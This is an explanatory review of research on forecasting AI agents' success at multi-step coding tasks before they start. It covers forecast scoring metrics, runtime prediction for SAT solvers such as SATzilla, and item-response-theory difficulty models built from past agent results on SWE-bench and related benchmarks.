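# Can AI agents forecast their own success on multi-step tasks before attempting them?

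## What it means to forecast success before starting, and how forecasts are scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using software that lets it read files, run commands and react to the results. An attempt takes time and money and may well fail, so it is useful to estimate the chance of success beforehand. Some researchers ask the model for this estimate, while others build a separate predictor from records of earlier attempts.

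*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer with an error in an authentication service. Before delegating the repair to a coding agent, the engineer asks how likely it is to work. The estimate, made before any code is written, is 72%, on the grounds that the issue is well defined and the error message points straight at the problem. The agent then produces a patch (a set of changes to the code), but the patch fails. Attempts in the paper's experiments ran for up to about 15 minutes.

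This does not show that 72% was a bad forecast. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred tasks a 72% chance of success and 28 of them fail, the forecaster has done well. Judging forecasts requires many of them, and some care about what is being forecast.

### Agents, runs and forecasts

A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a defined test of success. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and prompts and runs the loop in which it acts. "Agent" means the model and the scaffold together, as in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The scaffold can greatly affect how many tasks an agent solves, so a forecast needs to specify the scaffold as well as the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of software tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% of the same set with a better one.

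A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because a model's outputs vary between attempts. Anthropic points out that an agent might succeed on one task 90% of the time and on another only 50%. So even someone who knows everything about the task and the agent can only forecast a probability of success.

A pre-execution forecast is a probability of success stated before the agent has begun to solve the task. Kaddour and colleagues write the quantity as P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

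P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds on task t | I)

Here I stands for the information available when someone asks for a forecast. The "I" in the name suggests that the agent forecasts its own success, but the forecaster in the experiments is a second agent, built on the same model with its own prompt and restricted tools. The definition also covers forecasts made midway through a run or after it, when I includes the work done so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses a similar target for forecasts during a run, the chance that the whole attempt succeeds given its history so far. It uses this rather than the chance that the current step is correct, because a long task usually has many valid routes and no single correct next step.

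### What a forecaster has to go on

In the simplest case, a forecaster sees only the text of the task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this case in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by showing models short Python programming tasks and asking for a probability of success on each.

For a job in an existing codebase, the surrounding files carry information that the text may lack. The pre-execution forecaster of Kaddour and colleagues could read files, search the code and look through its version history. On a request to add a new dark-mode policy to the web browser qutebrowser, it gave 45% and named the main risk: the fix depended on an exact setting name inside Chromium, the browser engine underneath, which the agent would have to know without looking it up. (That patch failed too.)

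A forecaster can also draw on its own record on similar tasks. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine small work contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. The models could still see the earlier contracts, the submitted work and the outcomes, so a model that had just failed three times could take those failures into account when considering the next offer.

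Outside predictors may have even more information. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on public records of which agents had solved which tasks, and gave it the issue text, the state of the repository, the reference solution and the tests. The designer of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) has all of these, but an engineer with a new bug has no reference solution. Two forecasters may therefore score differently only because they had different information.

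A forecast may also come after the model has already attempted the task, because many current models reason at length, out of the user's sight, before they reply. On a short task, such a model can work out the full solution during this hidden reasoning, and its "forecast" then describes an attempt it has already made. Barkan and colleagues dealt with this on their short Python tasks by setting the hidden reasoning budget to zero.

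For tasks that take a person about three minutes, there is now almost no distinction between forecasting and solving, because a model can often solve them without writing down any reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this ability in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5.5 answered questions of that length with 50% reliability, and the length of question that the best models can handle this way has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The distinction is much clearer for tasks that need many tool calls, since a model cannot silently work through files it has not opened or test results that do not exist yet.

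On those longer jobs, it is also hard to say when an attempt begins, because reading the code is normally the first part of fixing it. Kaddour and colleagues let their forecaster look at the code but not edit files, run code or run tests, because an agent that could try things out might anchor on its own half-finished solution. In their experiment on multi-step tasks, Barkan and colleagues collected the first forecast only after the agent's first tool call. Both choices are reasonable, though Barkan's forecast comes, strictly, just after the start.

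Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks of real software repairs. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released after software developers had screened its tasks, has 500 issues from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue text and the codebase, and succeeds if its fix passes tests it cannot see. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built SWE-bench Pro to be harder. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, and 731 of the tasks are public. Its reference fixes average 107 lines across about four files, and the tasks may take a professional hours or days.

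Both benchmarks quickly became outdated. By February 2026 the best score on Verified was about 81%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting Verified results because some tests rejected correct work and models had seen some of the solutions in training. Pass rates on the public part of Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In the forecasting studies, "success" means that the hidden tests passed, which usually but not always means that the repair was good.

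### Scoring a set of forecasts

Suppose an agent states its chances on four tasks and then attempts them.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | success | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | failure | 0.64 |
| C | 0.7 | success | 0.09 |
| D | 0.6 | failure | 0.36 |

Four tasks are far too few to conclude anything about a real agent, but they are enough to show what each score measures.

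Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates, so about 70% of the tasks given 0.7 should succeed. The crudest check is overconfidence, which is the mean forecast minus the actual success rate. The mean forecast here is 0.75 and the agent succeeded half the time, so its overconfidence is 0.25. Overconfidence was positive for every model that Barkan and colleagues tested. But errors can cancel in an average. An agent that gives 0.9 to half its tasks and 0.1 to the rest, and succeeds on 50% of each group, has zero overconfidence even though its forecasts are off by 0.4 in both groups.

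Expected calibration error (ECE) detects this. It sorts forecasts into bins of similar probability, then averages the absolute gaps between mean forecast and success rate, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. If A and B are in one bin and C and D in another, the first bin has a mean forecast of 0.85 and a success rate of 0.5, a gap of 0.35. The second has a gap of 0.15, so the ECE is 0.25. If each forecast has its own bin, the ECE for the same data is 0.45. Because ECE depends on the binning, small differences between studies mean little.

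A worse weakness of ECE is that a forecaster who says 0.5 for all four tasks gets a perfect score of zero without distinguishing any task from any other. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, a study of calibration in chemistry models, classes calibration errors as "improper" scores for a similar reason: they measure only calibration.

The Brier score, a stricter measure, is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The four squared errors in the table add up to 1.10, which gives a Brier score of 0.275. Forecasting 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, so by this measure the agent's forecasts were worse than forecasts that carried no information.

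A line of algebra shows what the Brier score rewards. If a run's true chance of success is p and the forecaster states q, the expected squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term disappears when q equals p, so a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. No forecaster can remove the second term. It is largest, at 0.25, when the agent has a 50% chance of success on a task, and close to zero when the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. A mediocre Brier score can therefore come from a poor forecaster or from tasks whose outcome is largely luck.

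The agent in the example gave higher forecasts, on the whole, to the tasks it went on to solve, which none of these scores shows clearly. The ability to rank successes above failures is called discrimination, and the usual measure of it is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In medicine, the same measure is called the c-statistic and is used to judge risk scores, as *Perioperative risk scores* explains.

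Two successes and two failures make four success-failure pairs. A (0.9) succeeded, and its forecast is higher than those of both failures, B (0.8) and D (0.6). C (0.7), the other success, has a higher forecast than D but a lower one than B. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

So the same four forecasts rank tasks fairly well but have a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.5. Subtracting 0.25 from each gives 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, which removes the overconfidence and improves the Brier score to about 0.21. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order has not changed. Good ranking and good calibration are separate, and calibration is often much easier to achieve after the fact.

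In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that classifiers' calibration could get worse even as they made fewer errors. The most effective correction was often temperature scaling, a simple method that divides a network's raw scores by a single fitted number.

A similar correction can improve the calibration of agents' probabilities. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated probabilities to observed outcomes, to the probabilities that GPT-5.2-Codex gave when it reviewed finished patches. This reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58 because a rising curve doesn't change the order of the probabilities. The corrected probabilities closely matched outcomes on average but were still poor at distinguishing good patches from bad ones.

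A good ranking is enough for someone who can run only ten of a hundred tasks, but someone deciding whether one particular task is worth running needs the probability itself to be about right. The set of runs being ranked also matters. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found that an AUROC pooled over many tasks can be high when the forecasts only separate hard tasks from easy ones.

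### Three views

One view is that a predictor can estimate a task's difficulty from the task itself. Ge and colleagues apply this view to coding agents, and it grew out of work on predicting how long combinatorial solvers (programs that search huge numbers of combinations) will run. A second view is that models contain usable information about their own limits, which researchers can draw out by asking the right question, training the model suitably or examining its internal activations. A third is that the forecasts agents state are too optimistic to act on, and Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues supply much of the evidence for it.

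## Predicting how long a solver will run from the features of a problem

Since at least the mid-1990s, researchers have tried to predict how long a program will run on a given input. Much of this work concerns combinatorial solvers, and the standard example is the satisfiability problem (SAT).

A SAT problem has variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses, called a formula. Each clause names a few variables, some with a "not" in front, and at least one of these items must be true. For example, setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies all three of the clauses "a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c", so this formula is satisfiable. A formula is unsatisfiable if no setting works. Three variables allow eight settings, and each extra variable doubles the number, so 300 variables allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

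SAT is NP-complete, so every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. But the worst case describes only the hardest formulas of a given size, so it is a poor guide to how long a particular formula will take. Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues (2014) point out in *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* that solvers often need only seconds for formulas from hardware and software verification with hundreds of thousands of variables. The same solvers can get stuck on handmade formulas with a few hundred variables, so a prediction based on size alone would be wrong about which of the two takes longer.

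### The hardness peak of random formulas

The best-known link between a formula's features and its difficulty comes from random 3-SAT. A program generates each formula by picking three variables at random for each clause and negating each with 50% probability. In the early 1990s, researchers found that the difficulty of these formulas depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. When there are few clauses per variable, almost every formula has a solution, and solvers usually find one quickly. When there are many, almost every formula is unsatisfiable, and solvers reach contradictions early. The average running time peaks at about 4.26 clauses per variable, where half of the formulas are satisfiable.

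The ratio is trivial to compute, and the peak has appeared at the same value for different solvers. But it still leaves much of the variation in running time unexplained. When Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues ran a leading solver on 400-variable formulas at the peak, the running times differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

The ratio is much less useful for formulas from real applications, which have structure that random generation would almost never produce. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) predicted how long the solver Minisat would take on a set of formulas used to check hardware. A model given only the numbers of variables and clauses was typically off by a factor of more than 12, compared with about 1.5 for a model given all of the paper's features.

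### Building an empirical hardness model

Some problems have no such peak. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of goods, and the seller looks for the set of bids that brings in the most money without selling anything twice. If the bids are $10 for a lamp and a table together, $7 for the lamp and $6 for the table, the seller should take the two single bids. With many overlapping bids, this is another NP-complete problem. But the seller can always accept some bid, so there is no ratio at which problems switch from solvable to unsolvable.

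In 2002, Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham, in *Learning the Empirical Hardness of Optimization Problems*, took a statistical approach instead. They gathered auction problems from nine widely used families, measured many features of each, and used regression to relate the features to the running time of CPLEX, a commercial solver. The result is an empirical hardness model, a statistical model that predicts a solver's running time on a problem from measurable features of that problem. The same three researchers, in *Empirical Hardness Models*, later set out the method in five steps:

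1. Choose a solver. Nobody needs to know how it works inside.
2. Choose a source of problems that resembles the ones to predict.
3. List features that a program can compute quickly from the problem itself.
4. Run the solver on many problems, recording the features and the running time of each.
5. Fit a model to some of the problems and test it on the rest.

The third step depends on expert knowledge, since there was no automatic way to find good features. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) started with 84 features of SAT formulas, divided into nine groups. They dropped features that took too long to compute, never varied or gave unstable values, which left 48.

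| Group | What the features measure | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Problem size | numbers of clauses and variables, and their ratio | 3 |
| Variable-clause graph | how many clauses each variable appears in, and the reverse | 10 |
| Variable graph | how many other variables each variable shares a clause with | 4 |
| Clause graph | which clauses have variables in common | 0 |
| Balance | how often variables appear with and without "not", and how many clauses are very short | 10 |
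| Closeness to Horn form | how many clauses have at most one variable without "not" (formulas made only of these are easy) | 6 |
| Linear programming | how close a solution with fractional values comes to a true-or-false one | 0 |
| Tree-search probing | how soon a short systematic search runs into contradictions | 7 |
| Local-search probing | how far short runs of trial-and-error improvement get | 8 |

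The regression then fits an equation of the form

log(running time) = w₀ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a feature or the product of two features, and each w is a weight. The fit chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (actual log time − predicted log time)² + δ Σ w²

The second sum is a small penalty (δ was 0.001 in SATzilla) that stops the weights from growing very large when several features measure nearly the same thing. Logarithms matter because running times range from milliseconds to weeks. On a log scale, a tenfold error counts the same for a one-second run as for a one-hour run.

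Some runs take so long that researchers have to stop them. Xu and colleagues stopped any run that reached 1,200 seconds of processor time. Dropping these runs would make hard problems look rarer than they are, and counting them as 1,200 seconds would make those problems look easier than they are. Xu and colleagues first fitted a model with the unfinished runs set to 1,200 seconds, then used it to estimate how long each of those runs would have taken, given that it took more than 1,200. They refitted the model with these estimates and repeated the process until the estimates converged.

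They also left out about a third of the collection, the formulas that none of their seven solvers could finish in time. Their results therefore apply to problems that at least one available solver can handle, and someone with a new problem does not know whether theirs is one of these.

### Features that come from trying

The probing features in the last two rows of the table come from running a solver for about one second of processor time per probe and recording its progress. They were among the most useful features. For random formulas at the 4.26 ratio, where the ratio itself can't help with prediction, the most important feature was the number of clauses that short runs of a local-search program satisfied. This is surprising because local search starts from a complete guess and keeps changing it, while the solver whose running time was being predicted searches systematically through a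 tree of partial settings.

Probing weakens the claim that difficulty can be predicted from the task alone, because a probe is a small attempt at solving the task. Under the definition used for agents, a forecast based on probes is not purely a pre-execution forecast. Kaddour and colleagues did not let their forecasting agent run code, so it had no comparable information.

Features computed without attempting a problem also carry some information. In one test, Leyton-Brown and colleagues removed all the probing features and fitted a decision tree with only two yes-or-no questions to formulas with 100 variables. Its predictions of whether formulas at the hardness peak were satisfiable were right more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. They found no sign that accuracy fell on formulas with up to 600 variables, which could take a day to solve.

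### Choosing the solver with the lowest predicted time

Different SAT solvers are good at different formulas. People usually tested all the solvers on a sample of formulas, then used the one with the best average performance on every new formula. SATzilla fits a separate model for each solver, predicts how long each will take on a new formula, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time.

Suppose there are two solvers, A and B, and three formulas, with times in seconds.

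| Formula | Predicted A | Predicted B | Actual A | Actual B | Choice | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 20 | 900 | A | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 30 | 1,000 | 50 | B | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 90 | B | 90 |

Always using A would take 1,060 seconds, and always using B would take 1,040. Choosing by prediction takes 160, plus about nine seconds to compute features for the three formulas. Always choosing the faster solver would take 110. Every prediction in the table is wrong by a factor of between 1.5 and 3. The choice for the third formula is also wrong, but it adds only 50 seconds because the two solvers' run times are close on that formula. The choice matters most when the run times differ greatly, which is also when it is easiest to get right.

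If all the predictions were ten times too high, the choices would stay the same, because selection depends on discrimination and not on calibration.

Before computing any features, the full SATzilla system runs one or two solvers for a few seconds in case the formula is easy. Running one solver for five seconds solved 48% of the random formulas, so these needed no forecast. If computing the features takes more than 60 seconds, as it did for 19% of the industrial formulas, the system runs a fixed backup solver instead of making a prediction.

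In the 2007 SAT Competition, which had more than 30 entrants, SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. In its developers' tests on a mix of random, handmade and industrial formulas, it took 159 seconds on average, including the time spent computing features, compared with 389 for the best single solver. The competition is stronger evidence because other people chose the formulas and ran the solvers.

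SATzilla kept winning medals in later competitions, but by 2012 it no longer predicted running times. It instead used a classifier that picked a solver directly, with larger penalties for mistakes that wasted more time. That year it placed first in three of the four categories it entered and second in the other.

### How accurate the predictions are

Hutter and colleagues made the broadest comparison of prediction methods, using 11 solvers and 35 sets of problems. The problems included SAT, route planning for a travelling salesperson, and mixed integer programming, a general format for planning and scheduling problems. They expanded the SAT features to 138, adding, for example, the time needed to compute the other features.

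Of the six methods compared, random forests did best overall. A random forest averages the predictions of a set of decision trees, each of which sorts problems into small groups by their features and predicts the group's average log running time. Minisat's running times on a mixture of competition formulas spanned almost six orders of magnitude. The random forest's predictions were typically off by a factor of just under 3. The regression method behind the early SATzilla was off by a factor of about 10, which was still accurate enough for SATzilla to win medals.

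The factor of 3 probably makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. Hutter and colleagues stopped runs after an hour and counted them as taking exactly an hour. The average run in this set took 2,009 seconds, so many runs had probably hit the limit, and for those the model only had to predict that the solver would not finish within the hour.

Better predictions also take longer to make. On the hardware-checking formulas, the quickest features took 11 seconds on average to compute, and predictions from them were typically off by a factor of 1.8. The full set took 136 seconds and reduced the typical error to a factor of about 1.5. The solver runs averaged 834 seconds, so computing the full set took about a sixth as long as running the solver.

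A prediction of running time can also become a forecast of success, if success means finishing before a deadline T. If errors in log time follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

P(finish by T) = Φ((log T − predicted log time) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the predicted time is 400 seconds and the deadline is 1,200. With the random forest's error on the competition formulas (σ = 0.47 in base-10 logs), the forecast is about 84%. With the older method's error (σ = 1.01), the same prediction gives only about 68%.

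Howe and co-authors predicted success directly, according to Hutter and colleagues. They studied planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They predicted each planner's chance of success and running time, then tried the planners in order of chance divided by time, highest first. A planner with a 50% chance in 20 seconds would go before one with an 80% chance in 100 seconds. If the two succeed independently, and the second runs only when the first fails, this order takes 70 seconds on average and the reverse takes 104.

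### Lucky runs and restarts

Many solvers make random choices, such as which variable to try next, so the same solver can finish a formula in a second on one run and take hours on another. Gomes, Selman and co-authors found in work from 2000 that the running times of many SAT solvers tend to follow a power law, as summarised in the longer auction paper by Leyton-Brown and colleagues. The chance that a run lasts longer than t shrinks only in proportion to t^(−α), for some constant α. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely long runs are not very rare. If α is 1 or less, the average running time is infinite.

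The features of a formula can't be used to predict which run will be lucky, but restarts can remove most of this uncertainty and also make the solver faster. Suppose a solver has a 50% chance of finishing in one second and otherwise takes 10,000 seconds. Its average running time is about 5,000 seconds. If it instead gives up after one second and starts again with new random choices, it needs two attempts on average, or two seconds. The chance of needing more than ten seconds is less than one in a thousand.

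Agents also vary from run to run, but restarting is safer for a SAT solver. The solver can check a proposed solution almost instantly, so it loses only time by restarting. A coding agent that cannot see the hidden tests may not detect that its last attempt failed.

### Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas

A solver can stop at the first setting that satisfies a formula, but to show that a formula is unsatisfiable it has to rule out every setting. Running times therefore vary more for satisfiable formulas, and the features that predict them differ between the two cases. Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues found that once they separated the cases, one feature for each was enough to make good predictions on random 3-SAT. For satisfiable formulas the feature was the progress of a short local search, and for unsatisfiable ones it was an estimate of the size of the search tree, which a program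 gets by following a few random branches to their ends.

Of course, nobody knows beforehand whether a new formula is satisfiable, since that is the question the solver is there to answer. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess. It was right for 94% of random formulas and 92% of industrial ones, but only 70% of handmade ones. SATzilla uses the guess to weight the predictions of two models:

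predicted log time = p × (satisfiable model) + (1 − p) × (unsatisfiable model)

where p is a weight that depends on the classifier's output and the formula's features. On random 3-SAT, the gain in accuracy from this was fairly small.

### Estimating the remaining cost during a run

A forecaster can also predict runtime after the solver has started. Haim and Walsh (2009), in *Online Estimation of SAT Solving Runtime*, let Minisat search for a while, recorded measures such as how deep it went and how far it jumped back after a dead end, and predicted the total number of dead ends. Minisat restarts regularly, and each attempt is 1.5 times as long as the one before. Including the predictions from earlier attempts slightly improved later predictions. Satisfiable formulas were again harder to predict, because the search can end suddenly at any point.

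Haim and Walsh then used the estimates to choose between two versions of Minisat with different restart schedules. They started both, made a prediction for each, and stopped the one that looked slower. On satisfiable hardware-checking formulas, this reduced the total work to 83% of what random choice would have required. Perfect choices would have reduced it to 33%. On their other two sets of satisfiable formulas, they also got only about a quarter of the possible saving. On unsatisfiable formulas, where the two versions differed less, the method took slightly more work than choosing at random.

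### New kinds of problem and new solvers

An empirical hardness model describes one solver on problems from one source. Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham warn that the model may work on problems from other sources but is not guaranteed to.

The theory has the same restriction. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, ask how many sample problems it takes to find a solver that is nearly the best on average. The number needed is at most about

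c (H/ε)² (d + ln(1/δ))

H is the largest possible cost of a run, ε is the error allowed in estimating each solver's average cost, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and c is a constant. The number d measures how varied the set of solvers is, and it is less than 3 for seven solvers. So a modest sample can be enough, although halving the error takes four times as many problems. The result holds only if future problems come from the same source as the sample.

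SATzilla's medals are partial evidence that runtime models work on new problems. It learned from the 2002 to 2006 competitions and won in 2007 on new formulas from the same broad categories. Unusual problems can cause much larger errors. On a very mixed set of integer programming problems, the older regression method made a few predictions with enormous errors. Random forests avoid this because they never predict a time outside the range of their training data, but this also means they cannot predict that a new problem will take longer than any in that data.

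The solver matters as much as the source of the problems. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Eureka finished 84% of the industrial formulas and 40% of the random ones, while Kcnfs06 finished 13% and 81%. Because the order of difficulty reversed, a single difficulty score for each formula, of the kind used in item response theory, could not describe both solvers.

One way around this is to give the model information about the solver as well as the problem. Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues trained random forests on problem features and the 76 settings that affect how CPLEX searches. The forests could predict running times for new combinations of settings on new problems, usually to within a factor of about 3. But the solvers were all versions of the same program, and the new problems came from the same sets as the training problems.

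## The case for forecasting from the task: difficulty scores learned from other agents

When one coding agent fails a task, others usually fail it too, so the results of past agents are evidence of how hard the task will be for the next one. A predictor can learn which features hard tasks share and use them to score tasks that no agent has tried. A single difficulty score for each formula would not have worked for both of the SAT solvers Eureka and Kcnfs06, which were much less alike than coding agents are and were strong on different kinds of formula.

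### One scale for agents and tasks

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different versions of an exam. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each agent has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty β. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

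An agent with ability 1 has a 73% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the forecasts unchanged.

Researchers can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they start with a table of which agents solved which tasks and use a program to search for the values that best explain it. This is fairer than comparing pass rates when different agents have attempted different tasks. Suppose half of a group of strong agents (ability 2) solve one task, and half of a group of weak agents (ability −1) solve another. Both tasks have a 50% pass rate, but the model assigns the first a difficulty of 2 and the second a difficulty of −1.

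*CWE-bench* (2026) applies the model to 250 security tasks that 11 agents each attempted four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the top group of agents, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 61% for a middle group and 42% for the rest. For a task one unit harder, the formula gives about 55%, 37% and 21%. Even the strongest agent has a predicted chance below 50% on 66 of the tasks.

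The model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) tested this in *DARE*, using 125 agents that had each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They split the agents into two groups, ranked the tasks by failure rate within each group, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

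| How they split the agents | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later submissions | 0.92 |
| One common scaffold and all others | 0.91 |
| Stronger and weaker agents | 0.89 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models | 0.81 |

The last comparison had only 12 agents on one side and 9 on the other, so its failure rates are coarse and the true agreement is probably higher. Some of the agreement may come from faulty tests, which fail every agent alike, but it still helps forecast whether an agent will pass those tests.

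### From past results to new tasks

IRT alone cannot score a task that no agent has attempted. Running many agents on it would provide a score, but this is expensive: according to Ge and colleagues, putting a single agent through SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. Their alternative has two stages. They first fit the IRT model to past results, which gives a difficulty β for each known task. They then fix those difficulties and fit a regression that predicts them from the tasks' features:

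predicted β = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature, each w is its weight and b is a constant. This is the same kind of penalised regression that SATzilla used to predict log running time. The regression predicts a new task's difficulty, and the IRT formula combines that difficulty with an agent's ability to give the probability that the agent will succeed.

As an example with invented weights, suppose b is −2, each point of solution complexity adds 0.5 and each point of required knowledge adds 0.3. A task rated 4 for complexity and 3 for knowledge has a predicted difficulty of 0.9, so an agent with ability 1 has a 52% chance of success. A task rated 1 for complexity and 2 for knowledge has a predicted difficulty of −0.9, and the same agent's chance is 87%.

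The real predictor uses 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 12 of them after reading the issue, the tests and the reference solution. It rated, for example, how specific the error description was, how much specialised knowledge the task required and how complex the solution was. GPT-5.4 gave the other three after exploring the repository: the size of the codebase, how spread out the fix was likely to be, and the complexity of the programming languages.

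Ge and colleagues also tried embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it reads a text. Here the text was the task and its reference solution, followed by a question about how difficult the task would be for a coding agent.

On the agent's side, they split ability into two parts, one for the model and one for the scaffold:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β)))

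Scoring models and scaffolds separately makes it possible to combine results from different benchmarks, because the same agent rarely appears on two public leaderboards but the same model often does. In a joint fit of four benchmarks, model abilities ranged from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scaffold abilities ranged from −3.0 to 1.5. The scaffold scores are less reliable because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once in the data, and those that appeared with a strong model tended to get some of the credit for the model's success.

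The joint scale also makes benchmarks comparable. The average difficulty was −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO, a benchmark in which agents must make programs run faster. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a typical Verified task would therefore have about a 22% chance on a typical Pro task and 2% on a typical GSO task.

Adding the model's ability score to the scaffold's predicts results well. Ge and colleagues hid all the results of some agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, then predicted those results on known tasks. The AUROC was 0.930 on Verified, compared with 0.852 for a forecast that used only each task's average pass rate. The method cannot make these predictions for a model that is missing from the data, because that model has no ability score.

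### Results on new tasks from known benchmarks

In the main test, Ge and colleagues held out tasks instead of agents. They trained the predictor on four-fifths of a benchmark's tasks and forecast every agent's result on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each task had been held out. They did this separately for four benchmarks. The fourth, Terminal-Bench 2.0, consists of tasks that an agent performs through a command line.

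| Benchmark | Agent's average only | With task features | With other agents' results on the task | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.870 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.925 | 0.932 |

All the numbers are AUROCs. The baseline in the first column uses an agent's success rate on the training tasks as its forecast for every task, so the difference between the first two columns is what the task features contribute.

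The oracle is an IRT model fitted to all the results, including those it then predicts. It shows how accurate predictions could be, at best, with one ability score per agent and one difficulty score per task. The features close slightly more than half of the gap between the baseline and the oracle on Verified, and about 30% on Terminal-Bench.

The oracle is too demanding a standard for GSO, though. The third column comes from a separate test in which Ge and colleagues hid a random fifth of the individual results, so the predictor usually had other agents' results on the same task. It scored only 0.810 on GSO, far below the oracle's 0.916, which suggests that the oracle had partly memorised the results. Predictions from the features scored 0.787 without any results for the task. The comparison is rough because the two tests withhold different data, but the features seem to capture most of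 what is predictable on GSO.

The ratings and the embeddings did about equally well, and combining them added little. On Verified, for example, the ratings alone reached 0.840 and the embeddings 0.824. The ratings are more attractive because a person can read them and see why a task received a high difficulty score.

### What a forecaster would have on a real task

The ratings behind these results draw partly on the reference solution and the hidden tests, which nobody has for a new bug.

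Ge and colleagues measured how much this matters by adding the sources of information one at a time. They reselected the 15 most useful ratings for each row below, so the last row differs slightly from the results above.

| Information available | Verified | Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
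| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The second row, which uses the issue text and the repository, is the realistic case for a new bug. On Verified, these two sources raise the AUROC by 0.079 over the baseline, compared with 0.127 for the full set. They provide more than four-fifths of the full set's improvement on Pro and nearly all of it on Terminal-Bench. On GSO they provide none, and the AUROC of 0.713 is slightly below the baseline. This makes sense for optimisation tasks, where the request may only name a slow function and the difficulty lies in finding a faster method.

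Even the realistic row may be somewhat too favourable. The issues in SWE-bench Verified are public, and OpenAI found that some of the solutions were in models' training data, so the rating model may have memorised a fix that was left out of its input. On Terminal-Bench, the rating model's input also included the benchmark's label of easy, medium or hard, which is already a human forecast of difficulty.

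### Which features make a task hard

Ratings by a language model can vary from one request to the next. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, used only features that a program can count. Their data covered 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, with an average of 4.8 runs per task. All runs were by one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold. It succeeded on every run for about half of the tasks and failed on every run for about a third.

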